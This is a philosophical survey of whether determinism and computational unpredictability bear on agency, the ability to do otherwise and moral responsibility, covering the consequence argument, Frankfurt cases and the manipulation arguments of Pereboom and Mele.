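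### Whether being hard to predict makes something an agent

Two recent papers disagree about whether computational difficulty has anything to do with agency. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), Azadi argues that being unpredictable from outside is part of being an autonomous agent. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal states do not depend only on its immediate surroundings, its own internal logic helps generate its actions, and it both senses and changes its environment. Azadi then argues that any such agent capable of pursuing arbitrary goals must be able to run any program. If so, Turing's result would apply to it, and no general method could determine whether such agents will ever reach a given state.

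The proof doesn't establish this. It constructs an agent whose internal rule imitates a universal computer, which shows that some agents fitting the definition can run any program, but not that all can. A heating controller that stores last week's temperatures, uses them to set when it comes on, and warms the room seems to fit the definition too, and it can't run arbitrary programs. The requirement that the agent can pursue arbitrary goals might exclude the controller, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Even if the proof worked, the result would be about whether an agent will ever do something, with no time limit, so it wouldn't rule out calculating what John will have for breakfast tomorrow. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real agents don't have. The paper also denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, although computers are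 the standard example of machines that can run any program.

Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, argues that we can't infer agency from computational difficulty. Clech considers an agent whose fixed internal rule settles every choice but takes an impractically long time to calculate. The difficulty may prevent prediction, but the rule still determines the choice and leaves the agent no second possibility.

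A compatibilist can agree with that. Clech also says that determined agents lack "substantive agency", but this follows from the paper's definition of the term, which requires that earlier conditions do not settle the act. Clech acknowledges that compatibilists may reasonably define freedom differently, so the paper explains what incompatibilists want but does not show that anyone needs it.

Clech also requires that nobody in contact with the decision has an exact prediction of it beforehand, even one that plays no part in causing the act. Otherwise, Clech argues, the act only carries out an option that has already been identified, rather than being what first singles it out. The chooser in Newcomb's problem would fail this requirement if the predictor were infallible. But if he predicted her choice by running a copy of her reasoning on his computer, her reasoning still singled out the option,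 first in the computer and then again when she decided.

Clech has the better case on the narrower question of whether being hard to predict makes something an agent. A storm can be extremely hard to predict without choosing anything, and the traveller's phone compares its options even though anyone with the timetable can tell which it will pick. Difficulty of prediction may still matter to how choosing feels. The preprint *Computational Irreducibility and the Phenomenology of Free Will* proposes that the sense of having open alternatives corresponds to a real feature of the brain, its irreducibility. But the shopper in the cereal aisle can feel that she has many open alternatives even when her husband, who has watched her choose every week for years, already knows what she will buy.

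## Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

The shopper may feel that she could buy any box on the shelf, even if her husband knows which one she will buy, but neither her feeling nor his knowledge settles whether she could have bought a different one. The best-known argument that determinism rules this out is the consequence argument. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Neither the laws nor what happened before there were people is up to us, so nothing we do would be up to us either.

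Peter van Inwagen, in *Thinking about Free Will*, recalls coming up with the argument in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. Journals kept rejecting it because their referees thought they already knew that the conclusion was false. He explains the idea with a prisoner, Alice, who lives in a deterministic world and is going to stay in prison. If she is nevertheless able to escape, she must be able to bring about one of three kinds of future:

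- one that breaks off abruptly from the actual past
- one that follows smoothly from a different past, which differs from ours all the way back to the Big Bang
- one in which the laws of nature are different

Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that Alice can't bring about any of these.

### The argument in seven steps

The formal version uses an operator, N. "N*p*" means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The symbol □ means "necessarily", and the arrow means "if … then". Van Inwagen's 1983 version has two rules:

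- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as that seven plus five is twelve.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Beta is easy to accept at first. Suppose a storm hits an island and the lighthouse falls. If nobody had a choice about whether the storm hit, or about whether the lighthouse would fall if it did, then it seems nobody had a choice about whether the lighthouse fell.

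Let *P*₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before there were people, and let *L* be all the laws of nature. *P* can be any truth, such as that the shopper buys the low-sugar cereal. Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, sets out the derivation like this:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | □((*P*₀ and *L*) → *P*) | Determinism |
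| **2** | □(*P*₀ → (*L* → *P*)) | From 1, by logic |
| **3** | N(*P*₀ → (*L* → *P*)) | From 2, by Alpha |
| **4** | N*P*₀ | Premise: no one has a choice about the distant past |
| **5** | N(*L* → *P*) | From 3 and 4, by Beta |
| **6** | N*L* | Premise: no one has a choice about the laws |
| **7** | N*P* | From 5 and 6, by Beta |

Every step of this argument is consistent with deliberation causing action, so showing that it does is not an answer. The past and the laws may well lead to the purchase through the shopper's weighing of sugar against price. But if we replace *P* with the truth that she weighs them exactly as she does, the same seven steps show that she has no choice about how she weighs them. The fact that her weighing produces the purchase therefore doesn't give her a choice about the purchase. Carneades made much the same objection to the Stoics' answer about the doctor.

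### The untossed coin

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta fails. They first pointed out that Alpha and Beta together imply another rule, called agglomeration: if no one has a choice about *p* and no one has a choice about *q*, then no one has a choice about "*p* and *q*". They then described someone who could toss a coin but doesn't. Two things are true of the coin:

- It does not land heads.
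- It does not land tails.

Suppose a woman doesn't toss a coin, though she could have. Then it is true that the coin doesn't land heads, and also true that it doesn't land tails. She has no choice about either truth, because she can't control how the coin would land if she tossed it. But she does have a choice about whether both are true, because tossing the coin would make one of them false. So agglomeration, the rule that having no choice about each of two truths means having no choice about their conjunction, is invalid. Alpha and Beta together entail agglomeration, so at least one of them is invalid too. Since hardly anyone is willing to give up Alpha, Beta must be invalid.

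Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the meaning of N. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) examines the new version, in which N*p* says that *p* is true and that no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, *p* *might* have been false. If the woman had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, and it might have landed tails. So under the new definition she has a choice about whether it lands heads and about whether it lands tails, and the counterexample no longer works.

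With this definition, there is a good argument that Beta is valid. N*p* now means that *p* would still be true if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. If *p* and "if *p* then *q*" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then so would *q*. Hausmann argues that the revised rule follows from standard principles for reasoning about what would have happened, which is more support than van Inwagen had claimed for it.

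The repair makes the premises harder to defend, since they are now false if anyone could have done something such that the past or the laws might have been different. If laws are only patterns in the whole of history, as Dorst holds, they might turn out differently whatever people do, because history is not over. Gustafsson shows that the argument can survive this objection, because only one of the two premises needs the word "might". An incompatibilist can use "might" in the premise about the past and, in the premise about the laws, claim only that no one can act in such a way that the laws *would* have been different.

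Lampert and Waldrop (2026), in *Free Will and Intensional Operators*, report that many incompatibilists have replaced Beta with a simpler rule, Closure. Under Closure, if no one has a choice about *p*, and *p* necessarily implies *q*, then no one has a choice about *q*. If no one has a choice about the past and the laws, and these necessarily imply the shopper's purchase, it follows in one step that no one has a choice about the purchase. Lampert and Waldrop discuss a possible counterexample in which Nina raises her hand. If it is raining in Paris, it is true everywhere on Earth that it is raining in Paris. Similarly, if Nina raises her hand in this world, it is true in every possible world that she raises her hand in *this* world. "Nina raises her hand in this world" is therefore a necessary truth, so every truth necessarily implies it, including truths about which no one has a choice. By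 Closure, Nina has no choice about it either, yet it seems to be true because of what she chose to do.

The example may show that Closure fails for some everyday meanings of "having a choice". It doesn't damage van Inwagen's repaired argument, because a necessary truth would still be true whatever Nina did, so in his sense she has no choice about it. Compatibilists who accept his definition therefore do better to attack the premises instead.

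### Breaking a law

David Lewis attacked the premise about the laws in a 1981 paper, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen calls it "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism". Lewis distinguishes two abilities:

- **Strong:** being able to break a law, which means being able to do something that would itself break a law or cause an event that did.
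- **Weak:** being able to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken.

Suppose determinism is true and the shopper takes the low-sugar box. If she had taken the cheaper one, something earlier would have had to be different too. According to Lewis, history would have been the same until shortly before she reached for the box. Then a tiny "divergence miracle" would have occurred, perhaps a few neurons firing contrary to the actual laws. The rest would have followed lawfully, and she would have picked up the cheaper box. The miracle would have been over before she reached for it, so her reaching would not itself have broken a law, nor would it have caused the miracle. She therefore needed only the weak ability to take the cheaper box, whereas she would need the strong one to throw it faster than light.

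This makes "no one has a choice about the laws" ambiguous. If it means that no one has the strong ability, it is true, but it doesn't follow that the shopper had to take the low-sugar box. If it means that no one has the weak ability, the conclusion follows, but a compatibilist has no reason to accept the premise.

Gustafsson objects that Lewis holds only the remote past fixed. The past seems beyond our control because it is past, not because it was long ago. If everything up to the moment of action is fixed, no earlier miracle is possible, so for the shopper to act differently, her act itself would have to break a law of nature. He adds that nothing in her character or deliberation could then explain why she acted differently, which is the luck objection that libertarians face.

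Lewis's supporters can reasonably reply that if the shopper had taken the cheaper box, she would normally have thought something different a second before, such as "the price matters more". They don't claim that reaching for the box would have changed her earlier thoughts, only that people who act differently have usually decided differently first. If we held her last thoughts fixed, we would be asking whether she could have acted against the decision she had just made, which isn't what most people mean when they ask whether she could have bought the other cereal.

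*Ginet's Principle* (van Inwagen, 2025) raises a different objection to soft determinism, the view that determinism is true and people are still able to do otherwise. Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws of nature already determine that Tim will drink a third martini just after seven. A soft determinist says that Tim is able to stop at two. But Tim won't stop at two unless something happens first that is, as things stand, causally impossible. Van Inwagen therefore considers the ability to stop at two an ability to work miracles.

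Van Inwagen uses a story about a promise to show how odd it is for a soft determinist to say that a determined agent may be able to do otherwise. A soft determinist believes that next week she will answer "yes" to an important question, perhaps because a time traveller told her so. Her best friend's life depends on her saying "no", and he begs her to promise to say it. She would naturally reply that she couldn't keep such a promise. Her friend points out that, according to her own philosophy, she may be perfectly able to say "no". Van Inwagen isn't sure how a soft determinist could best explain the refusal.

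One explanation is that promising something you are sure you won't do is dishonest, even if you could do it. A man who knows he will skip the gym tomorrow shouldn't promise to go, though nothing is stopping him. This explains the refusal without assuming that you can't answer "no". The friend might still find it maddening to hear that you could save him but are certain you won't.

Van Inwagen also thinks compatibilists should reply that the miracles would be too small to notice and never happen anyway, because if determinism is true no one ever exercises an ability to do otherwise. He compares this to a pane of glass that is causally determined never to break. The pane would still break if someone threw a brick at it, and in that case it would not have been determined never to break. He doubts that either side can refute the other, and says he aims only to identify the drawbacks of compatibilism.

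Even if Lewis is right, he has explained what the shopper's ability would involve without showing that she has it. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends him against the charge that free action in a deterministic world requires miracles. However, she argues that his view of laws does not let him rule out that people can perform miracles, and that to rule this out he needs a broadly conditional account of ability.

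### "If she had chosen to"

On the simplest conditional account, which G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer defended in the twentieth century, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. The shopper could have taken the cheaper box, because she would have taken it if she had chosen to. She could not have flown home, because choosing to fly would not have got her off the ground. Both claims can be true in a deterministic world. This test is stricter than asking whether a person thought of an option while searching for the best one, because the traveller who thinks of taking a taxi during a strike would not get one even if she chose to.

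Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, describes the standard objection. A man in a coma might have healthy legs, so that he would walk if he chose to. But he can't choose to, so he can't walk in any sense that matters for responsibility. Applying the analysis again, to the choice itself, doesn't help. He would then be able to choose to walk if he would make that choice on choosing to make it, which raises the same question of whether he can make the extra choice.

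This refutes the simple analysis, but it doesn't show that determinism puts the shopper in the same position as the man in the coma. He can't choose anything, whatever reasons anyone gives him, whereas she is choosing and would choose differently if the price were lower. An incompatibilist has to say that she too was unable to choose the cheaper box, but the coma case gives no independent reason to think so.

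### Abilities as dispositions

Several compatibilists, including Michael Fara, Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin, have tried to keep what was right in the conditional analysis. They start by observing that a thing can have a disposition, or tendency to respond in a certain way, without showing it. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. A disposition can also fail to appear when it apparently should. In Fara's example, which Whittle discusses, wood tends to burn when heated but won't burn in a vacuum chamber. The wood keeps its disposition, but the vacuum "masks" it. So "it would burn if heated" is too simple an account of a disposition, and "she would do it if she chose to" may be too simple an account of an ability for the same reason.

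According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), Fara and Vihvelin explain abilities as dispositions to respond in certain ways to one's own trying. Fara's account covers only what people do by trying, so it doesn't explain what makes someone able to try. Vihvelin's account deals better with the coma case. In *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* (2013), she argues that people have free will because they have a bundle of dispositions, including those needed to choose for reasons, and their surroundings are free of obstacles. On a view like this, the man in the coma has lost some of these dispositions, or something is masking them, while the shopper has them all and nothing masks them. The shopper keeps them when she picks the low-sugar box, just as the glass stays fragile in the cupboard.

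Whittle objects that this proves too little. She distinguishes global abilities, which a person can exercise in a good range of circumstances, from local ones, which are tied to particular circumstances. Sally can sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is in the room. She has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. Incompatibilists can agree that determinism leaves global abilities intact, but they say it threatens the ability to do otherwise in the exact circumstances one is in.

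Across a hundred afternoons much like this one, there might be small differences in the prices, the shopper's mood and whether she remembers her dentist. If she bought the cheaper cereal on thirty of them, that would be enough for a global ability to buy it. But if determinism is true, she would buy the low-sugar cereal on every afternoon that matched this one in every detail, including the state of every neuron.

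The compatibilist can reply that nobody normally holds that much fixed. When we say that Sally can't sing in front of her aunt, we mean that she would freeze whatever she was wearing and however hard she tried, not just that she is silent in one exact arrangement of particles. Lewis seems to have had a similar idea in notes found after his death in 2001. According to *Nihil Obstat*, by Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, he proposed that someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, and that an obstacle is a "robust preventer". The aunt seems to be one, but the precise state of the shopper's neurons doesn't, since a slightly higher price for the low-sugar box might have changed the outcome.

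This gives compatibilists a principled place to stop adding details, and it fits how people talk about ability outside philosophy. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that blaming Tim for his third martini requires that he could have stopped at two that evening with everything else exactly as it was. The two sides then disagree about which facts to hold fixed when asking what a person could have done. The consequence argument can't settle this because its premises already hold fixed the whole distant past and all the laws of nature.

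### Several futures at the level of agency

List has a different proposal about what to hold fixed. He places the alternative possibilities that free will requires at the level at which we describe agents, beliefs and choices, and calls them "agential" possibilities. A system that is deterministic at the physical level can still have several possible futures at this higher level.

A small model shows how. Suppose that two physical states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, differ only in the positions of a few ions in the shopper's brain. In both, she has the same beliefs and desires and is still comparing the boxes. A psychologist would count them as a single state, "undecided":

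| Physical state | Agential state | Next physical state | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***s*₁** | Undecided | *t*₁ | Takes the low-sugar box |
| ***s*₂** | Undecided | *t*₂ | Takes the cheaper box |

The physics is deterministic because each physical state has only one successor. But the shopper's agential state, "undecided", can lead to her taking either box. If what a person can do depends on her agential state, the shopper can take either.

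The obvious objection is that the second future appears only because the description leaves something out. "A die rattling in a cup" also covers many physical states, which between them lead to all six numbers. If the die was in a state that would make it land on four, it seems misleading to say that it could have landed on six. We just didn't know which state it was in. Likewise, if the shopper was in *s*₁, she was going to take the low-sugar box, and calling her "undecided" doesn't change that.

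List's defenders can deny that this is a matter of ignorance. Even someone who knew every physical detail would find that the shopper's beliefs and desires did not settle which box she took. And since physics has no concepts of options or choices, it would be odd to use it to determine which options she had. This is a fair reply to the charge of ignorance. But psychology doesn't describe ions either, and that omission doesn't show that the ions left both boxes open to her.

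The model also has a problem that more knowledge would not solve. Everything about the shopper as an agent is the same in *s*₁ and *s*₂, including her reasons and how she has weighed them so far. The two futures differ because some ions she knows nothing about are in different positions. List's possibilities therefore face the luck objection that critics raise against libertarians. They show that "more than one thing could have happened" can be true at one level and false at another, but the shopper would presumably want the difference between the two futures to depend on her.

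List applies the same approach to AI systems. In his view, a deterministic program could have alternative possibilities if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent choosing among several actions.

### Frankfurt's cases

All these replies assume that it matters whether people could have done otherwise, which some philosophers doubt. When the church authorities told Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he supposedly answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett takes this as a sign that a person can act freely without alternatives, since nobody thinks Luther was disowning his decision. List thinks instead that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which Luther wasn't prepared to do.

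Van Inwagen agrees with Dennett that someone in such a position can't do otherwise. He argues that a person can't choose one option when the reasons for the other seem clearly and decisively better, so free choices are rare. Dennett thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning that van Inwagen had shown the view to be absurd. But van Inwagen doesn't conclude that people are rarely responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian by the time he sees him, but he is still to blame because he could have avoided driving drunk. A politician who has become incapable of refusing bribes may be to blame for taking them because of choices he made when he was young. Van Inwagen's *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025) again defends the claim that a person is responsible only if he could have acted otherwise on at least one occasion.

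In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. In a common version of his example, Jones is deciding whether to shoot Smith. A neuroscientist called Black, who wants Smith dead, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign that he is about to decide against shooting, the device will make him decide to shoot. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, so the device does nothing.

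Because of the device, Jones could not have avoided deciding to shoot. Yet he seems as blameworthy as he would have been if Black had never existed. If so, the consequence argument could be sound without threatening responsibility. Van Inwagen agrees that the problem of free will would then lose much of its interest. He also says that many philosophers who now call themselves compatibilists do not reject his conclusion about the ability to do otherwise, but have lost interest in the question because they think responsibility doesn't require that ability.

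A philosopher who treats abilities as dispositions might say that Jones kept the ability to decide against shooting, because the device would only have masked it, as the vacuum chamber masks the wood's tendency to burn. Vihvelin also denies that Frankfurt's cases refute the principle. *Dispositional compatibilism and Frankfurt-type examples* (2008) replies that the cases remain powerful even on her understanding of "could have done otherwise".

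The standard reply, which David Widerker and Robert Kane developed, is a dilemma about the sign that Black relies on:

- **The sign guarantees the decision.** Then something before the decision already determined what Jones would decide. Incompatibilists think that this would excuse him, so the example can't simply assume that he is to blame.
- **The sign doesn't guarantee the decision.** Then, even after showing no sign of changing his mind, Jones might still have decided not to shoot. By the time the device could detect this, he would already have done otherwise.

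The dilemma works well against the original example, but philosophers have since designed others to escape it. Pereboom thinks there may be cases in which nothing determines an agent's action and she still could not have refrained. In his best-known example, Joe is tempted to cheat on his taxes. He can decide not to cheat only if he first pays more attention to the moral reasons against it, and it is up to him whether he does. Paying more attention would trigger a device that made him cheat. Joe doesn't pay more attention, and he cheats without the device intervening. Because paying more attention is necessary for an honest decision but wouldn't guarantee one even without the device, nothing has to determine in advance what he will do. Joe could have paid more attention, but Pereboom replies that this alternative can't be what makes him blameworthy, since he had no idea that it would have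 made any difference to his guilt.

John Martin Fischer answers the other half of the dilemma. He accepts that Frankfurt's example can't prove that a determined Jones is to blame. But he argues that it does suggest Jones wouldn't be excused merely because he had no alternative, since Black's device took away his alternatives without affecting how he decided. If determinism does excuse Jones, it must be because of how his decision came about.

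## Whether a determined agent is the source of its action

Jones reasoned his way to the decision to shoot Smith, and a compatibilist may say that this makes him the source of the decision, but his reasoning had causes too. Similarly, the shopper chose the low-sugar box by weighing sugar against price, but she didn't build the brain that did the weighing, and she probably never chose to be someone who listens to her dentist. Krumm and Müller's "computational sourcehood" doesn't remove the worry that she did not produce the computation behind her choice, because it would show only that a predictor had to run her reasoning.

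In philosophy, "sourcehood" means that an action originates in the agent in whatever way free will or responsibility requires. Caruso (2014), in a summary of Pereboom's views, distinguishes source theorists, who think responsibility depends mainly on how an action came about, from leeway theorists, who think it depends on whether the agent could have done otherwise. Among source theorists, Fischer thinks a determined agent can be the source of her action in the required way, and Pereboom thinks she can't.

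### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can be the source of an action in the required way, whether or not determinism is true. Slightly condensed, his argument goes like this:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
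3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some preferences, values or ideals to guide it.
5. So she must be truly responsible for those too, which means that she must have chosen them.
6. She could choose them only in the light of still earlier preferences, values or ideals, and so on without end.
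7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ever truly responsible for anything.

Julius decided to like broccoli and eventually did. Julius changed this preference on purpose, but because of an existing wish for a healthier diet. If Julius had chosen that wish too, some earlier value would have guided the choice, which starts a regress. Julius would be no more responsible for the wish if it began with a random event than if it began with a gene.

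Strawson defines "true" responsibility as the kind that would make it at least intelligible for God to punish some people justly in hell and reward others in heaven. He thinks people believe they have it because of how choosing feels. Suppose you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake, and someone outside the shop is collecting for Oxfam. What happens next seems entirely up to you, even if you believe in determinism, and being fully aware of your own deliberation seems enough to make you truly responsible. Strawson calls this a mistake. However carefully you deliberate, each step of your thinking goes as it does because of features for which you are not ultimately responsible.

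Most critics reject step 2. Strawson agrees that compatibilists can define responsibility so that step 2 is false, for example as acting without threats, hypnosis or compulsions, but he argues that this kind of responsibility could never make punishment ultimately just. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some common-sense ideas about responsibility support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it.

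Step 2 assumes that a person can be responsible for an action only if she was already responsible for something that led to it, which would mean that responsibility can never begin. But if a small boy deserves some credit for not snatching his sister's toy, as Mele thinks, then responsibility can begin, in a small way, with a choice made by someone who did nothing to create himself. Strawson's claim that such a choice could not justify eternal torment is plausible, but his argument is less convincing against milder forms of blame.

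### Acting from a process that responds to reasons

Compatibilists still have to explain what makes an action the agent's own. Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account best fits the idea that deciding is a computation. As Fischer explains in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), a person acts freely when she acts from her own, suitably reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, and it is reasons-responsive if good enough reasons would have changed the action it produced.

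The shopper passes this test. A compulsive thief fails it, because he might take the same box even with a police officer watching, although both actions could be fully determined. The test concerns the process that actually produced the action, so Jones can pass it even though Black's device left him no alternative.

The traveller's phone would also pass a simple version of the test, since it changes its answer when the fares change. But R. Jay Wallace's account requires a general ability to understand moral reasons and act on them, which most adults have and the phone lacks. Manipulation arguments are meant to show that a person could meet all these conditions and still not be responsible.

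### Pereboom's four cases

In each of Pereboom's cases, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for his own advantage, and does so. He always meets four conditions that compatibilists have proposed:

| Who proposed it | What it requires | How Plum meets it |
|---|---|---|
| **David Hume** | The action is in character, and no irresistible desire forces it | He often gives selfish reasons too much weight, and he could have resisted this desire |
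| **Harry Frankfurt** | The agent wants to be moved by the desire that moves him | He wants his desire to kill White to be the one he acts on |
| **Fischer and Ravizza** | The agent's reasoning responds to reasons | He would not have killed White if he had expected much worse consequences for himself |
| **R. Jay Wallace** | The agent can understand moral reasons and act on them | He usually acts morally when his selfish reasons are weak |

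The cases differ only in what made him reason as he did:

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like technology. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. Without the button, he would not have killed her.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly and would, in his present circumstances, decide to kill White.
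- **Case 3:** Plum's community trained him to reason in this way, and completed the training before he was able to resist it.
- **Case 4:** Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. It shouldn't matter, for example, whether the neuroscientists did their work a few seconds before the murder or forty years before. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond his control determined his decision every time. (Cohen's case of Betty and the two buttons adapts this sequence to deliberation.)

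Pereboom specifies that the same brain processes realise Plum's reasoning and decision in all four cases. If Plum is his deliberation, then he, and not some outside force, decided to kill White even in Case 1. Identifying him with his deliberation therefore can't explain why he is responsible in Case 4 but not in Case 1. Anyone who relies on this identification has to either say that Plum is responsible in all four cases or look for something else that responsibility requires.

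### Mele's zygote

Alfred Mele's example leaves the adult agent untouched. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would grow into a man who would bring it about, and creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up mentally healthy and unusually self-controlled. No one has coerced him into any relevant attitude, and he is well informed and deliberates reliably. Thirty years later he judges that a certain action is best, performs it for that reason, and so brings about the event Diana wanted. Mele's zygote argument has two premises and a conclusion:

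1. Because of how his zygote came to exist, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the origin of his zygote and the origin of any normal zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele is undecided about the first premise. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what about the zygote's origin is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is that earlier events determined everything he does, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept the first premise. If it is that Diana manipulated him, then Ernie differs from ordinary people, whom nobody designed, and the second premise is false.

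A defender of the argument could reply that Diana's plan merely helps us notice something that is also true of everyone else in a deterministic universe. But then Ernie should still seem unfree without Diana. Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by accident and does the same things to Plum. That removes the manipulator but leaves a strange interference with Plum's brain. If we remove the interference too, we are left with Case 4, the case in dispute.

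Mickelson suggests that the problem with Ernie is instead that he did not create himself. This would be true even if the laws of nature left some things to chance. If this explanation is right, the story supports Strawson's conclusion that free will is impossible, rather than the conclusion that determinism rules it out.

### Looking for a relevant difference

Compatibilists have replied in two main ways. Those who take a "soft line" accept that a manipulated agent isn't responsible but claim that she differs from an ordinary determined agent in some way that matters. Those who take a "hard line" say that she is responsible. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), point out that a philosopher can take the soft line on one case and the hard line on another.

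Two of Mele's examples support the soft line. As a young man, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings about it, so he freely set out to get rid of his misgivings. He succeeded and now kills people for pleasure. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased her values as she slept and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that this desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him.

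Chuck and Sally now have similar values and similar abilities to respond to reasons. Frankfurt thinks that only the agent's state at about the time of action matters, so he would have to judge them alike. But many people blame Chuck and not Sally. To explain this, some compatibilists add a historical condition that the agent must not have acquired her values in a way that bypassed her ability to assess and control them. If they are right, a complete description of someone's present deliberation isn't enough to determine whether she is to blame. Similarly, two phones running the same program will choose the same journey, even if the owner installed the program on one and a hacker installed it on the other.

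A historical condition can excuse Sally but not Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he existed and he had no earlier values for her to replace. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says that Fischer drew the line between Pereboom's first two cases. On Fischer's view, the reasoning in Case 1 isn't Plum's own, but in Case 2 it is, and he is responsible. Pereboom replies that the reasoning is as much Plum's own in Case 1 as in Case 2. Buckareff (2025) goes further than Fischer, arguing in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Plum isn't acting intentionally in Case 1.

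Neil Levy objects that historical conditions only move the problem to an earlier stage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), he argues that nobody controls the character she starts with, and that luck also affects how she later changes it, through her mood or what happens to occur to her. In his words, "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". Chuck shaped his own character, but he already enjoyed torturing animals when he began. A compatibilist can answer that the historical condition was meant only to exclude interference like Sally's, and that nobody needs to have earned her starting character.

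According to other soft-line replies, Plum and Sally may lack responsibility because a manipulator used them as tools. But the De Marco and Cyr survey includes the case of Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changed her in the same way. Natalie seems no more responsible than Sally, although nobody used her.

Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, object instead to the assumption that Diana could know exactly what Ernie would do. Like Ismael, they deny that determinism makes perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. This is a fair point about Diana, but other manipulators don't need to be certain. Few people would blame Sally more for her decision if there had been a small chance that she would faint before making it.

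Sally's decision was not determined in this version and she still seems blameless, so determinism isn't what makes her seem blameless. The same may be true of Plum in Case 1. But De Marco and Cyr say it is hard to construct a version of Ernie's case in which he meets the usual libertarian conditions and still doesn't seem responsible. Ernie's case is therefore harder for compatibilists than Plum's or Sally's, even though nobody interferes with his brain.

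### Accepting that the manipulated agent is responsible

Fischer takes the hard line on Ernie. He first describes a case in which John and Mary's contraception fails and they have a son, Ernie, who thirty years later performs some action in a deterministic universe. His responsibility for it obviously doesn't depend on whether his parents meant to have him. Fischer then changes their intentions step by step, so that they want a child, then a child of a particular kind, and finally a child who will perform this very action, which they believe they can ensure by conceiving him at a certain moment. None of these changes seems to affect Ernie's responsibility. Fischer argues that Diana's intentions therefore don't affect it either.

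People who first consider the case in which Diana creates Ernie tend to conclude that no determined agent is responsible. Those who start with John and Mary can conclude that Ernie is responsible even when Diana creates him. Fischer calls this a stalemate because the zygote argument gives no reason to start with one case rather than the other. He claims to have shown only that the story raises no new problem for compatibilism, not that Ernie is responsible.

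Michael McKenna similarly reads Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He says an open-minded person should start with Case 4 and think it unclear whether Plum is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, it should remain unclear in Case 1. Caruso gives Pereboom's answer that someone undecided about Case 4 should be open to new evidence, which Case 1 may provide. That is reasonable, but John and Mary may also provide evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

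The hard line is much less attractive in cases like Sally's, where an innocent person wakes up as a murderer. McKenna tries to make it more acceptable by pointing to real people whose values change suddenly and without their control, as some new parents and religious converts report. Other philosophers say that manipulated agents are responsible but less blameworthy. Moore objects that McKenna and another defender of the hard line rely too heavily on the agent's point of view, which would be much the same whether or not anyone had manipulated her.

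The most defensible compatibilist position probably treats Sally and Ernie differently. Sally isn't to blame because the psychologists replaced the values of a person who already existed. Ernie never had any other values, and he is as much the author of his actions as anyone else in a deterministic universe. But this doesn't show that he or anyone else deserves to suffer for what he does.

### Yudkowsky on being the ultimate source

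Yudkowsky discusses the demand for an ultimate source in *The Ultimate Source*, using the example of a man outside a burning orphanage who agonises about what to do, then runs in and rescues a toddler. The man would not have gone in if his parents hadn't once told him that people should help one another. Yudkowsky denies that his parents therefore made the decision for him.

One of his reasons is that the man's present self "screens off" his upbringing, meaning that once his present state is taken into account, his upbringing makes no further difference to what he does. If *A* is his running into the building, *B* is the complete present state of his brain and surroundings, and *H* is his earlier history, then

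P(*A* | *B*, *H*) = P(*A* | *B*)

If different parents had somehow produced exactly the same brain in front of the same orphanage, the man would still have run in.

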